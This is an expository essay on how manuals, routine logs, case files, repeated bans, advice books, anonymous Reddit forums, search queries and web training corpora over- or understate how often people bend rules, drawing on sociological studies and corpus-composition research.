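### Rules that nobody follows

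In the late 1940s, Alvin Gouldner's research team watched people at work at an American company that mined gypsum and made wallboard from it, and compared what they saw with the rule book, according to Talking About Organizations' *Patterns of Bureaucracy*. In *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy*, Gouldner called a rule "mock" if managers didn't enforce it and workers didn't obey it. His best-known example is the plant's no-smoking rule, which the fire insurer wanted. Everyone ignored it except when the insurer's inspector visited, so the inspector could honestly have reported full compliance.

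Other rules at the same plant worked differently. Managers and workers both supported the safety rules and mostly kept them, a pattern Gouldner called "representative". Managers tried to enforce the absence rules but workers resisted, a pattern he called "punishment-centered". A rule book presents all of these rules in the same way, so a reader who has never visited the plant can't tell which ones matter in practice.

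*Crime and Punishment in the Factory* (Bensman and Gerver, 1963) described a more serious breach at an aircraft plant. When a bolt and its nut didn't line up, workers could force the fit by cutting a new thread with a tap, a hard steel tool. This made the join less secure, and the company could dismiss a worker merely for owning a tap, but at least half of the workers in a position to use one owned one. Foremen and the plant's own inspectors tolerated discreet use, but workers hid their taps from the Air Force's inspectors.

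This figure counts workers who owned a tap, whether or not they used it, so it sets an upper limit on how many workers tapped bolts but doesn't show how many bolts they tapped. Those who did were not necessarily hostile to the company, and may simply have wanted to finish the wing on time. Bensman and Gerver argue that people in an organisation pursue several aims at once and that a violation can be part of their ordinary dealings with each other.

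Some rules are impossible to keep while doing the job. *Inevitable violations?* (Catino, 2026) recounts a study of British Rail in the 1990s. The railway banned shunters, who join wagons, from standing between two wagons while either was moving. But many couplings were too short to connect once the buffers were fully extended, so shunters stood between the wagons as the wagons eased together. Replacing the shunters would not have changed this, because the new ones would have had the same couplings.

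These studies are selective too. A sociologist is unlikely to become known for studying a plant where everyone follows the safety rules, and Catino cites research suggesting that written policies with almost no effect on daily practice are less common than scholars often imply. Books about workplace cheating also go out of date. *Still "Staying Loose in a Tightening World"?*, a review of Gerald Mars's *Cheats at Work* three decades after its publication, found that old forms of cheating had disappeared while new technology had made others possible.

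### Signatures for checks that nobody made

Aircraft mechanics use the term "pencil whipping" for filling in a form without doing the work. DOM Magazine's *Norms* describes mechanics who entered tyre pressures they hadn't measured so that a plane could leave on time. Nothing went wrong at the author's workplace, but the article links the same habit elsewhere to a crash that killed 261 people.

Routine forms remove most of the selection that shapes news. A mechanic must complete the log whether or not anyone checked the tyres, so the chances that someone writes about a violation and about compliance (*a* and *b* in the earlier model) are about equal. Nearly all the distortion in these records therefore comes from people concealing violations.

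If mechanics skip 100 of 1,000 tyre checks but sign for 95 of the skipped ones, the log will show five missed checks, or 0.5%, when the real rate is 10%.

Forgetting to sign for completed checks can raise the apparent rate of skipping. If mechanics forget to sign for 2% of the 900 checks they made, the log will have 18 more blanks, and a reader who treats every blank as a missed check will get a rate of 2.3%, which is still far too low. But if mechanics skipped only one check in 1,000 and were equally forgetful, blanks would make up about 2% of the log, some 20 times the true rate of skipping. Routine forms therefore tend to understate common violations, but a reader who counts every blank as a violation could overstate rare ones.

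People sometimes bend rules by falsifying the paperwork itself. In an employee survey published by the National Institute of Justice, almost two-thirds of respondents reported misconduct other than theft, such as falsifying time sheets.

A file can also be accurate on every page and still give a false picture of how people reached a decision. Since 2006, Italian law has required a complex assessment of merit before a judge can become president of a court. Catino reports that a commission of six had to assess 1,050 applications between 2014 and 2018, with an average of at least eight or nine reports on each. The commission was supposed to use these reports, at least 8,400 in total, to calculate about 30 indicators per candidate. In practice, its members often ignored the dossiers, and factions within the judges' association bargained over the posts. The commission still completed every formal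 step, so a historian with only the archive would find an elaborate system of promotion by merit.

The bargaining became public through a scandal in 2019. Unauthorised work on Italian railway tracks became public through an accident in August 2023, when a train killed five workers at Brandizzo, near Turin. The traffic controller had refused three times to authorise work on the line. In the following days, unions and the judiciary received hundreds of reports from workers who said that supervisors had sent them onto tracks without authorisation. Catino concludes that starting work before authorisation was widespread, perhaps systemic. He relied on documents, interviews and press coverage gathered after each scandal, which can show that a practice existed but not how often it happened.

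### Why clinic files are "bad"

Leaving things out of a file need not be dishonest. In *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten*, a German translation of a 1967 chapter, Garfinkel (2000) explains why his team couldn't get the information it wanted from a Los Angeles psychiatric clinic's files about how the clinic chose its patients. Nearly all of the 661 files recorded the patient's sex and which clinician conducted the intake interview, but 56% lacked the patient's occupation. Where the clinic had turned someone away, the reason was missing in 20% of cases, and in 45% the researchers couldn't tell whether staff had planned the meeting that decided on admission or improvised it.

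The time needed to collect information explains some of the gaps, because a clinician can see a patient's sex at a glance but has to ask for a work history and write it down. Staff also don't know who will read a file later or why, and candour can damage a career. Garfinkel adds that clinicians develop unofficial ways of reporting that let them do their other duties while keeping managers misinformed in ways that suit the clinicians.

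His main explanation is that a patient's file works more like a contract than a bank statement, which should give every reader the same complete account. Clinicians keep the file in case they must one day show that they treated the patient as a clinic should. Scattered notes are enough for that, since a colleague who knows the patient, the staff and the clinic's habits can piece them together when needed. An outsider without that knowledge sees only sloppy records.

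Garfinkel explicitly denies that such files contain only what should have happened. Most entries may be true, but the files are biased because staff kept only the facts they thought worth keeping. Staff who left out an occupation, for example, were not hiding anything improper.

Later evidence fits Garfinkel's account. *Psychiatric records*, a study of 35 clinics in New York City, found that files always included the diagnosis and identifying details that the clinics needed for reimbursement, but documented the patient's mental state and medical history poorly. Ginsberg, a psychology professor, applied Garfinkel's argument to mental health records in 1999 and partly blamed the data that insurers and other payers demand. Ngin, in *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals*, found that the notes nurses rely on most to care for patients usually stay out of the official record.

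Some clinicians also distort records deliberately. In *The Ethics of Tailoring the Patient’s Chart*, psychiatrists and trainees at two medical centres gave examples of clinicians adjusting what they wrote, sometimes to benefit the patient. The researchers did not try to measure how common this was.

Official statistics reflect these habits because clerks compile them from the files. Zimmerman (1969), in *Record keeping and the Intake process in a Public Welfare Agency*, followed Garfinkel in treating the production of official rates as a subject of study. If caseworkers decide which of an applicant's claims need supporting documents, a count of unsupported claims partly measures those decisions.

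### What a repeated ban proves

Historians often reason that if authorities keep forbidding something, people must keep doing it. On this view, a manual is evidence of the conduct it condemns, which would reverse the usual bias of prescriptive text.

A repeated ban is stronger evidence that an act was common when authorities seldom repeat bans on rare acts. Suppose that half of the acts a town forbids are common and half are rare. If the council renews 60% of its bans on common acts and 40% of its bans on rare ones, 60% of renewed bans will concern common acts, only slightly more than the 50% among all bans. If it renews only 6% of its bans on rare acts, the figure rises to 91%.

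Renewal of a rule is therefore good evidence that people were breaking it when the renewal takes the authorities effort or money, or responds to events. A decree that raises the fine, describes a new trick or includes a complaint that people ignored the last decree was probably prompted by real offenders. The British Rail rule is an example, since crushing between buffers had been one of the main causes of serious accidents. A reader could have inferred from the rule that shunters used to stand between moving wagons, but only observation could establish that they still did.

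Frequent repetition of a rule doesn't show that people often break it if the repetition is automatic. Cabin crews announce on flight after flight that passengers may not smoke because regulations require the announcement, though hardly anyone smokes. Legislators copy clauses from older codes, and a single notorious case can produce a permanent ban. Rules against grave offences don't show that the offences are common either. Every legal system forbids murder, and would do so even if there were only one murder in a generation, because the harm alone justifies the ban.

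A lack of written warnings can be just as misleading. Managers at the gypsum plant didn't mind smoking, so they had little reason to remind workers of the rule against it. They did fight with workers over absence, and presumably issued plenty of warnings about it. A historian who counted the warnings would learn which rule the managers cared about, but might wrongly conclude that workers obeyed the smoking rule. When everyone tolerates a petty offence, the number of written prohibitions could even fall as the offence becomes more common.

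Assuming that people did the opposite of what Victorian marriage advice told them would have been roughly right for the women in Mosher's survey. But this method can't distinguish advice people ignored from advice they followed. Manuals also told parents to feed and wash their babies, and the same assumption would wrongly imply that most parents did neither.

### Books that teach cunning

Some advice books recommend breaking the rules, most famously Machiavelli's *The Prince*, written around 1513 and printed in 1532. Machiavelli promises to describe how people really live instead of how they ought to. He argues that a ruler should break a promise when keeping it would hurt him, because other people are bad and would not keep their promises to him.

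Machiavelli makes a claim about how often people deceive, but he supports it with examples rather than a count. He favours rulers whose deceptions had large consequences, such as Pope Alexander VI, who he says did nothing but deceive. A duke who honoured a treaty for 30 years would be less useful as a lesson. Even if Machiavelli was right about Italian princes, his claim may not apply to shopkeepers, who did not face the same temptations and dangers.

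Machiavelli probably meant the advice in *The Prince*, though some readers have doubted it. Rousseau thought he was pretending to instruct kings in order to warn their subjects, and the historian Garrett Mattingly argued in 1958 that the book was satire. But Machiavelli told a friend in a letter of December 1513 that he hoped the book would help him find work with the Medici, who then ruled Florence. His longer book on republics, the *Discourses*, also defends some deception. He could still have exaggerated in *The Prince* to get noticed.

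Jonathan Swift's *Directions to Servants* (1745) is clearly satire. It advises servants on how to cheat their employers and blame breakages on a pet or on whoever was dismissed last. The joke depends on readers recognising the tricks, so the book is reasonable evidence that such petty cheating was familiar, though poor evidence of how often it happened. Swift also wrote as an employer.

It is harder to tell whether modern manuals of power overstate or understate rule-bending. Robert Greene's *The 48 Laws of Power* (1998) draws lessons such as "conceal your intentions" from historical anecdotes, and Jeffrey Pfeffer, a Stanford business professor, includes "break the rules" among his *7 Rules of Power* (2022). To make their advice seem prudent and their books necessary, such authors have to persuade readers that ruthless people are everywhere and that the readers have been too innocent to notice.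 Both claims can be true of some offices, but they help sell copies whether or not they are true. Many buyers may want only to feel worldly, so even a bestseller is weak evidence that its readers deceive anyone.

Fieldwork among managers offers a partial check on the advice books. According to *Moral Mazes* (2021), a summary of Robert Jackall's study of American corporations, bosses are expected to shield loyal subordinates from the consequences of their mistakes, up to an undefined point. A subordinate who goes over the boss's head can lose that protection. Greene's first law, never to outshine the master, would be sound advice in such a company. But Jackall's managers depended heavily on patrons and loyalty, which often requires no deception and breaks no written rule. The manuals may be right that formal procedure explains only part of how companies work, but they may exaggerate how much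 of the rest is plotting.

### Which way each kind of text leans

Prescriptive and official texts overstate how much people bend rules in some cases and understate it in others. The table shows the likely effect of each type on a reader who takes it at face value.

| Type of text | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Manuals, codes and conduct books | Understate rule-bending, especially petty breaches that everyone tolerates |
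| Routine forms and logs | Understate common violations; forgotten entries can overstate rare ones |
| Case files and dossiers | Understate, mainly by leaving out how staff really reached decisions |
| Repeated bans and warnings, read as evidence of offences | Overstate rare and grave offences; miss tolerated ones |
| Serious books on cunning | Overstate calculated deception |
| Satirical advice | Overstates how often people use tricks that are real and familiar |

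Unlike routine forms, official accident inquiries lean towards showing rule-breaking. Catino cites a finding that rule violations contributed to 70% of accidents in some industries. A reader of inquiry reports would see broken rules in most of them, but investigators don't write reports on shifts that end safely. Workers may have broken the same rules just as often on those shifts and then signed the usual forms. The British shunters, for example, broke the rules whenever the couplings were too short.

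## Anonymous confessions and advice forums

A mechanic who signs for a tyre check that nobody made has good reason to keep quiet, because the mechanic's name is on the form and admitting the lie could get the mechanic fired. Someone who describes the same check on a forum under an invented name risks much less. Anonymous writers do seem to hide less, but they still choose what to write about, and the forum's readers and rules affect that choice.

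### What anonymity does to concealment

In 2004 the psychologist John Suler described the online disinhibition effect, people's tendency to reveal more about themselves online than in person. According to *Beyond Social Media Analytics* (2020), the causes he listed include anonymity, invisibility, the delay between writing and seeing the reply, and weaker authority. A driver who admits on a forum to doing 50 in a 30 zone doesn't see anybody frown and can close the page before the replies arrive.

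The clearest measurement comes from Ong and Weiss (2000), who gave 155 students a questionnaire in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions*. They had separate information about whether 79 of the students had cheated. Among those who had, 25% admitted it when promised confidentiality, and 74% did when the questionnaire was anonymous. Suggesting that a behaviour was common or rare made no difference. The groups were small, since at most 79 students could have been known cheaters.

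A change that large could make text overstate cheating instead of understating it. Suppose a quarter of people cheat and nobody invents cheating. If only 25% of cheaters' accounts admit it, text can't overstate cheating, however much more often cheaters write. If 74% admit it, text would overstate cheating once cheaters were more than about 1.5 times as likely to write as everyone else.

People aren't always candid when they answer strangers through a screen. Few of those who secretly cheated in Höglinger and Jann's online game admitted it.

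Ma, Hancock and Naaman, in *Anonymity, Intimacy and Self-Disclosure in Social Media*, asked 269 Americans how comfortable they would feel posting about 36 topics, such as unpaid bills or what they disliked most about themselves. Some imagined posting on an app that showed their real names, and others on an anonymous one. Anonymity raised comfort by an average of 0.37 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and by more for unflattering topics than for flattering ones. Comfort fell by about 0.3 points for each extra point of intimacy on a seven-point scale, so an increase in intimacy of just over one point offset the average gain from anonymity. The study measured attitudes to imaginary posts, and none of the topics was about breaking a rule.

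Real posts show a similar pattern. *Beyond the Surface* compared public posts about ADHD and found deeper disclosures on Reddit, where people use pseudonyms, than on Facebook, which requires real names. People choose which site to use, though, so some of the difference may come from who posts on each.

Even a pseudonym can become risky once it has years of posts attached. Reddit users with something sensitive to say often open a throwaway account, a temporary one that they don't link to their usual name. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (Guo and Caine, 2025) cites earlier research which found that people used 96% of such accounts three times or fewer. *The Effect of Moderation on Online Mental Health Conversations* (2020) describes studies in which people used throwaway accounts to share stigmatised experiences, and posts from these accounts were more negative and more self-focused.

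People also use throwaway accounts for things other than confessions. Guo and Caine studied moderation records from 340 Reddit forums in 2019 and found that the odds of moderators removing a post or comment were about 72% higher if it came from a throwaway account. One of the removed items was an advertisement for explicit pictures. The records contained only 106 items from throwaway accounts, and the researchers could find only accounts whose users called them throwaways.

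Anonymous writers still have an audience to please. Huang and Li (2016), in *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts*, combined the results of 13 articles and found that anonymity was associated with slightly more conformity to group norms. Anonymous writers may therefore adjust their stories to suit the forum, which could mean overstating their rule-breaking on one forum and understating it on another.

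### How r/AmItheAsshole works

Reddit's forum r/AmItheAsshole has 24 million members, according to the magazine Nautilus. Users describe a recent conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They can also ask about something they haven't done yet.

Other users reply with one of five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the poster is not at fault, everybody is, nobody is, or the post needs more information. Readers vote the replies up or down. After 18 hours, a program labels the post with the verdict from the highest-scoring reply.

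In *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) used software to group nearly 103,000 posts by vocabulary, then named the groups by hand. They identified 47 topics, the most common being communication and relationships. Most posts combined at least two topics, such as family and money. Readers left more than 7 million verdicts on these posts, according to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026).

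Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, sorted posts into 29 types by what the person in each post might have done wrong. A post could belong to several types. More than 1,200 participants labelled about 5,000 posts, and a language model trained on their labels classified 369,161 posts from 2018 to 2021.

In 44% of posts, someone had done or wanted to do something that another person in the relationship disapproved of. Possible overreactions appeared in 36%, failures to do what someone expected in 24%, rudeness in 21%, broken promises in 9% and violations of privacy in 2%. In many of these disputes, it is unclear whether any rule exists. For example, one poster asked whether it was wrong to take other people's clothes out of the washing machine without hanging them up.

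The settings are also unusual. Weddings accounted for 4.2% of the situations, but few people spend that share of their days at weddings or preparing for them. Weddings bring together relatives, money and expectations, so they probably produce far more arguments per day than ordinary life does.

To check whether Reddit users are unusual, Yudkin and colleagues surveyed 510 people chosen to match the US population. The types of dilemma that were common on Reddit also tended to be common in the survey, with a correlation of 0.73. But the researchers asked people for an experience that had made them worry about being in the wrong, so the survey, like the forum, included only cases that people had doubts about. The result suggests that Reddit users have fairly ordinary worries, though it can't show how often people do things that don't worry them.

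### Who gets the blame

Nguyen and colleagues found that the final label cleared the poster and blamed the other side in 65% of posts in 2018 and 55% in 2019. In *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021), Botzer, Gu and Weninger counted individual replies to 7,500 posts with at least 50 comments each.

| Verdict | Share of 1.26 million replies |
|---|---|
| Poster not at fault | 57% |
| Poster at fault | 30% |
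| Nobody at fault | 7% |
| Everybody at fault | 6% |

The forum has a separate verdict for cases where nobody is at fault, so clearing the poster normally means blaming the other person. On that reading, 93% of the replies found somebody at fault. They blamed the other person in about 63% of cases and the poster in about 36%. Pleasant encounters give nobody a reason to post, so someone who took the forum as typical of family life would think almost every encounter involved a wrong.

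These figures also mean that only part of the forum counts as confession. Most of the blame falls on an absent person, so the posts resemble news about other people's misconduct, except that the writer is a party to the dispute.

### Why the posts are a poor sample of conduct

People post about disputes and doubts, so they have little reason to post about a habit that troubles nobody. Many US drivers don't regard going a little over the limit as speeding, and they are unlikely to ask a forum about it unless a passenger complains. People who keep or enforce rules also post sometimes. Yudkin and colleagues' catalogue includes people who reported someone to an authority and people who caused offence by telling the truth, and the second group appears in 14% of posts. The forum therefore omits many violations and includes acts of compliance only when they caused trouble.

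Posters also argue in their own defense, and how they tell the story can affect the verdict. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Zhou, Smith and Lee, who found that readers more often cleared posters who described themselves in the passive voice, as in "I was asked to leave". Such wording can make the writer seem less responsible for what happened.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested how narration affects the moral judgments of four language models. Software rewrote 2,939 posts without changing the underlying conflict. Small edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, altered 7.5% of the models' verdicts, which is within the range of variation when the models judged the same post repeatedly. Retelling the story from a different point of view, or without the forum's usual language, altered 24.3%. Adding a line of self-justification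 often made the models blame the narrator more. Human readers may be more or less easily swayed than the models.

None of this shows how often posters leave out their own worst behaviour. To find out, researchers would need the other person's account or a recording of the argument.

Some posts describe events that never happened. Readers can't check them, and they upvote gripping stories. Someone who invents a post has no real violation to hide and can add as many violations as the plot needs. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many posts people make up.

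Machine-written posts are a newer problem. ReddVisible's *AI is Burning Mods Out*, a newsletter article, reports one moderator's rough estimate that up to half of the submissions to r/AmItheAsshole now involve AI, including posts that people wrote themselves and then polished with ChatGPT. The forum bans AI use. A commercial detector classed about 13% of posts across Reddit as probably machine-written in 2024, but it flagged just under 6% in early 2021, long before ChatGPT, so some of its results are probably false alarms.

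Stricter methods of detecting AI-written posts can still miss many of them. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), a study of Reddit moderators, warns that simple rules of thumb identify only a small portion of these posts, and that neither people nor machines can reliably tell them from human ones. The large studies of the forum's dilemmas should include almost no AI-written posts because their data date from 2021 or earlier. The problem is a greater concern for van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who collected their posts in early 2025.

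Finally, the forum's rules prohibit posts about violence, revenge, reproductive choices and conflicts with large social groups. Someone who counted fights on the forum would therefore find very few, whereas violence dominated the front-page crime stories in Dorn's Arkansas newspapers. Both counts depend on what moderators allowed or editors chose to print, so neither is much help in estimating how often people hit each other.

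Researchers then filter the posts again. Yudkin and colleagues started with 509,230 posts and discarded more than a quarter, mainly to exclude those with fewer than five comments. This is a sensible way to remove junk, but it also removes confessions too dull to attract five comments.

### Confession boards

On r/confessions, another Reddit forum, people tell personal stories without asking for a verdict. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) took about 32,000 everyday situations from it and 30,000 from r/AmItheAsshole for a collection meant to help language models reason about social norms.

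People who post on confession boards have less reason to defend themselves, because they have usually admitted fault already and often have no one to argue against. However, they may not be typical. Botzer and colleagues found that forums where people confess to something immoral tend to attract users whose posts receive negative moral judgements. That could mean that these users behave worse than others, describe their behaviour more frankly, or both.

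The larger difficulty is that confession boards contain almost no accounts of people keeping rules. Passengers who buy a train ticket have nothing to confess, so nearly every confession about fares will come from a fare dodger, whether 1% of passengers dodge the fare or 40% do. The share of posts that describe a violation is therefore close to 100% and contains almost no information about how often people break rules.

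Comparing the number of confessions to different acts doesn't reliably show which acts are more common. If a board has ten times as many posts about infidelity as about fare dodging, infidelity could be more common, but it also makes a better story and weighs more heavily on people. Readers can't tell from the board which of these explains the difference.

### Private search queries

Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, an economist who used to work at Google, argues in *Everybody Lies* (2017) that search queries are more candid than surveys or social media. People have no audience to impress when they search, and a false question gets them a useless answer. On a forum, by contrast, someone can still win sympathy by posting about an invented debt.

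His study of the 2008 US presidential election gives this argument some support. In areas where a larger share of searches contained a racist slur, Barack Obama did worse than John Kerry's result there four years earlier would have predicted. This links what people typed to how they voted, and the forum studies have no similar check against behavior. But the study compares places, so it doesn't show that any particular person who typed the slur voted against Obama because of race.

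The main objection is that searching for how to break a rule doesn't show that the person broke it. Someone who searches for how to fake a receipt may be planning to do it, but could also be an auditor, a novelist or an employee who has just heard about a colleague doing it. Searches can also rise because a subject is in the news. Repeated searches by one anxious person can look like searches by several people, and Google's public search data show relative interest in a term, not how many people typed it.

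Inferring behavior from what people type can go badly wrong even when they have nothing to hide. Google Flu Trends estimated the prevalence of flu from searches, and in early 2013 its estimate of doctor visits for flu-like illness was more than double the official one. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues blamed this partly on Google's changes to its search service, which can alter what people type. The researchers could detect the error because health authorities count doctor visits, but nobody keeps such a count for most petty rule-bending.

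Search queries, like advice forums, also tend to miss experienced rule-breakers, because people search for what they don't know. Somebody who has padded expense claims for ten years has no need to look up how. A rise in searches about expense claims could mean that more people are cheating, or that a company has introduced a new expenses system that confuses honest and dishonest employees alike.

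### What a forum would show about padded expenses

Suppose employees in one country file 10 million expense claims a year and pad 2 million of them, or 20%. An advice forum receives 12 posts about padded claims, mostly because a partner or colleague objected. It receives another 28 about honest claims, perhaps because a manager queried a genuine taxi fare or a workmate mocked someone for not adding a little extra. If every poster tells the truth, 12 of the 40 posts, or 30%, describe a padded claim, so the forum overstates how common padding is.

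Now suppose that padding becomes normal. Employees pad 4 million claims, but hardly anyone objects any more, so padders write only eight posts. The people who file the 6 million honest claims post at the same rate as before, so they write 21. Padding now appears in eight of 29 posts, or about 28%. The share of claims that are padded has doubled to 40%, but a researcher who relied on the forum would conclude that padding had become a little less common, because the share of posts that mention it has fallen slightly.

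Posts about colleagues could also change how often padding appears. If, in the first case, another 60 people ask whether to report someone else's padded claim, padding appears in 72 of 100 posts, but the conduct rate is still 20%. These posts would show that padding causes arguments, and a sudden increase in them might mean only that a large employer had started asking staff to report each other.

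To correct these errors, a researcher would have to know how many claims people file and how likely people who pad claims and people who don't are to post. The forum provides neither figure. An anonymous survey, such as one that uses randomized response, at least has a known number of respondents.

### Reasons, excuses and detail

Anonymous posts are much better evidence of how people bend rules and how they justify it. Nguyen and colleagues reproduce a post by someone who wanted to apply for doctorates in aerospace engineering but had only one summer of research experience. The writer was thinking of listing professors' real projects and claiming to have helped with them. The writer reasoned that universities probably wouldn't contact every professor because they receive so many applications.

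The post records a method, a motive and an estimate of the risk. The application itself would contain only the false experience, and an official record of the lie would exist only if somebody noticed it. But the post doesn't show how many applicants do the same, or even that this writer did, since they were asking in advance.

The motives people give in anonymous posts are still self-reports, and writers have reason to choose ones that strangers will forgive. A person who pads expenses out of greed may prefer to mention low pay. A post that offers an excuse, however, is a direct example of someone making that excuse, although it is uncertain whether the same person would use it on an auditor.

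The verdicts are also reasonable evidence of what people condemn. When Yudkin and colleagues had online workers judge about 5,000 of the posts, the workers' judgements correlated at 0.59 with Reddit users' judgements. On average, 31% of the vote-weighted verdicts went against the poster. The share was 45% for cheating and 43% for lying, compared with 24% for failing to do what someone expected.

This disapproval could distort the record. If people expect strangers to condemn cheating, some will leave it out of their posts or not post at all, even from a throwaway account. A hundred posts about padded expenses could show which receipts people alter and what they tell a suspicious partner, but finding out how many people pad their expenses would require an audit of randomly chosen claims.

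## What training corpora contain, and which way the whole leans

A language model trains on a mixture of blogs, news, company pages, confessions and fiction. Whether that mixture overstates or understates rule-bending depends on how much of each genre it contains and how each genre misrepresents conduct. Researchers have roughly measured the amounts, but not how often the pages describe people bending or keeping rules.

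### The make-up of a web corpus

Most training text comes from web crawls, in which a program follows links and saves the pages it finds. The usual source is Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes such crawls. The pages are not labeled, so a developer can have trillions of words without knowing how many are news.

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, supplied the missing labels with a tool called WebOrganizer. They defined 24 formats, such as news article or tutorial, and 24 topics, such as health. They used a large language model to label a sample of pages, then trained a much smaller program to reproduce those labels. The smaller program sorted 200 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of cleaned web text.

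Personal blogs made up 22.9% of the tokens, product pages 11.5%, news articles 9.0% and comment sections (including discussion forums) 8.3%. Another 6.6% was nonfiction writing, which covers essays, memoirs and obituaries. Creative writing made up only 1.9%. By topic, 3.1% of the text was about crime and law.

That is about five tokens of personal blog for every two of news. Even if every page on crime and law were a crime report, there would be seven times as much blog text as crime reporting. Volume alone therefore favors the view that text understates how much people bend rules. But volume doesn't settle the question, because a blog post about sourdough may not mention any rule, while a court report is mostly about rules and breaches of them.

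The labels are also imperfect. The large model was confident of the format for only 79% of pages, and on those pages the small program's labels matched its labels about 92% of the time. Each page gets a single format, so a blog post with a hundred comments under it is labeled as either a blog post or comments.

### Why other corpora give different shares

Three other corpora, sorted into the same formats, look quite different. A dash in the table marks a format that the researchers did not name as one of the largest.

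| Format | WebOrganizer's web corpus | FineWeb sample | Blu-WERP | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 15.6% | 11.5% | 7.7% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 14.9% | – | 14.4% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 17.4% | – | 4.9% |
| Nonfiction writing | 6.6% | – | 15.1% | 12.2% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | – | 14.6% | 14.8% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | – | 15.9% | 14.6% |

The FineWeb figures come from *DoTA-RAG* (Ruangtanusak, Rungseesiripak and colleagues, 2025), which labelled 15 million documents from FineWeb, an open collection of web text. News is the largest category there, whereas blogs lead by a wide margin in WebOrganizer's corpus. One reason is that *DoTA-RAG* counted documents, while Wettig and colleagues counted tokens for WebOrganizer. If blog pages had 1,000 tokens each and news articles had 350, a collection with 100 of each would be 50% blogs by document but 74% blogs by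 token.

The choice of unit would explain the whole gap only if the average blog page were nearly three times as long as the average news article. That is conceivable, but the two teams also started from different crawls and cleaned them differently. Tokens are the better unit here because a model learns from each token, so a long page counts for more than a short one.

Filtering accounts for much of the difference in the last two columns. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*, by Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025), kept pages that resembled the questions in standard tests of language models. *FLUX*, by Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), accepted pages that passed either a similar filter or one that favours explanatory writing. This final step kept about 27% of the tokens. Such filters favour text that explains things, which is presumably why tutorials and encyclopedia-style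 articles take up so much of both corpora.

Language and labelling scheme matter at least as much. In *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) sorted 38 million texts in seven South Slavic languages with a different classifier. News made up more than 70% of the texts in Bosnian, Macedonian and Montenegrin, but 30% to 40% in Croatian and Slovenian. Forums ranged from under 5% in some languages to between 10% and 13% in others. The mix may also change over time, since on average 82% of the texts had not appeared in the team's previous crawl, two to three years earlier.

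A figure such as "9% news" describes one corpus after one round of cleaning. The shares could differ in the training data of the leading commercial models, because their developers add books, code and machine-written text to the web pages. They rarely publish the proportions.

### Where stories of conflict concentrate

Genre labels don't show what the people in a text do. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (Johnson, Ash and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. It examines Dolma, an open training corpus of three trillion tokens that combines web pages with news, books, Wikipedia and Reddit.

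The researchers cut documents into three-sentence passages and rated 400 of them by hand for conflict, among other qualities, on a scale from 1 (not central to the passage) to 5 (extremely central). A language model then rated 25,000 more passages, and a smaller program trained on those ratings scored about 13 million. On a held-out set, the program's conflict scores matched human ratings almost as closely as two people's ratings matched each other.

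Conflict was high on Reddit and in Project Gutenberg's old books, and low on Wikipedia. It was also high in passages about crime and law. Reddit and Gutenberg passages tended to tell events from someone's point of view, while passages about crime and law mostly described events from outside. The study's examples include a report from Norwich Magistrates' Court in which a doorman describes one woman punching another in a dispute over a handbag.

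This fits the earlier evidence that forums and fiction are full of trouble and that crime reporting is about other people. But conflict is much broader than rule-bending. It includes any opposition or tension, even a struggle with oneself or the weather, so a sailor in a storm scores high without breaking a rule. The scale also almost entirely misses petty rule-bending that nobody contests. Someone who quietly pads an expense claim might score 1.

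The study also doesn't show how much conflict Dolma contains overall. Three-quarters of the passages came from text that another program had classified as narrative, and Johnson and colleagues warn that their absolute figures don't carry over to the full corpus. Even in this story-heavy sample, ratings for conflict and other aspects of characters' experience clustered near the bottom of the scale, so most web text seems not to be about people in conflict with others.

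### What filters take out

Before training, developers filter web text for quality, toxicity and sexual content. Each filter changes which accounts of how people behave remain in the training data.

Wettig and colleagues measured the effect of two quality filters, using each to select about 30 billion tokens from a pool of 200 billion. The FineWeb-Edu filter scores pages for educational value, and the DCLM filter scores them by how closely they resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

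| Format or topic | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Topic: social life | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Topic: crime and law | 3.1% | 2.2% | 3.3% |

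The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters both cut news and product pages, one of which overstates rule-bending while the other understates it. They treat genres in which people confess, argue and make things up differently. FineWeb-Edu roughly halves comment sections and removes most text about social life, while DCLM increases comment sections by half and nearly triples creative writing. Two developers who start from the same crawl could therefore end up with quite different amounts of petty misconduct in their training data without having considered misconduct.

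Measuring each genre's share of a corpus misses part of a filter's effect, because the filter also selects among pages of the same genre. Wettig and colleagues copied only a filter's mix of topics and formats and picked the pages within them at random. Models trained on those pages kept 84% of the FineWeb-Edu filter's benefit on standard tests, but only 35% of the DCLM filter's. Most of the DCLM filter's benefit must therefore come from which blog posts or forum threads it keeps, and nobody seems to have checked whether those are the more honest ones.

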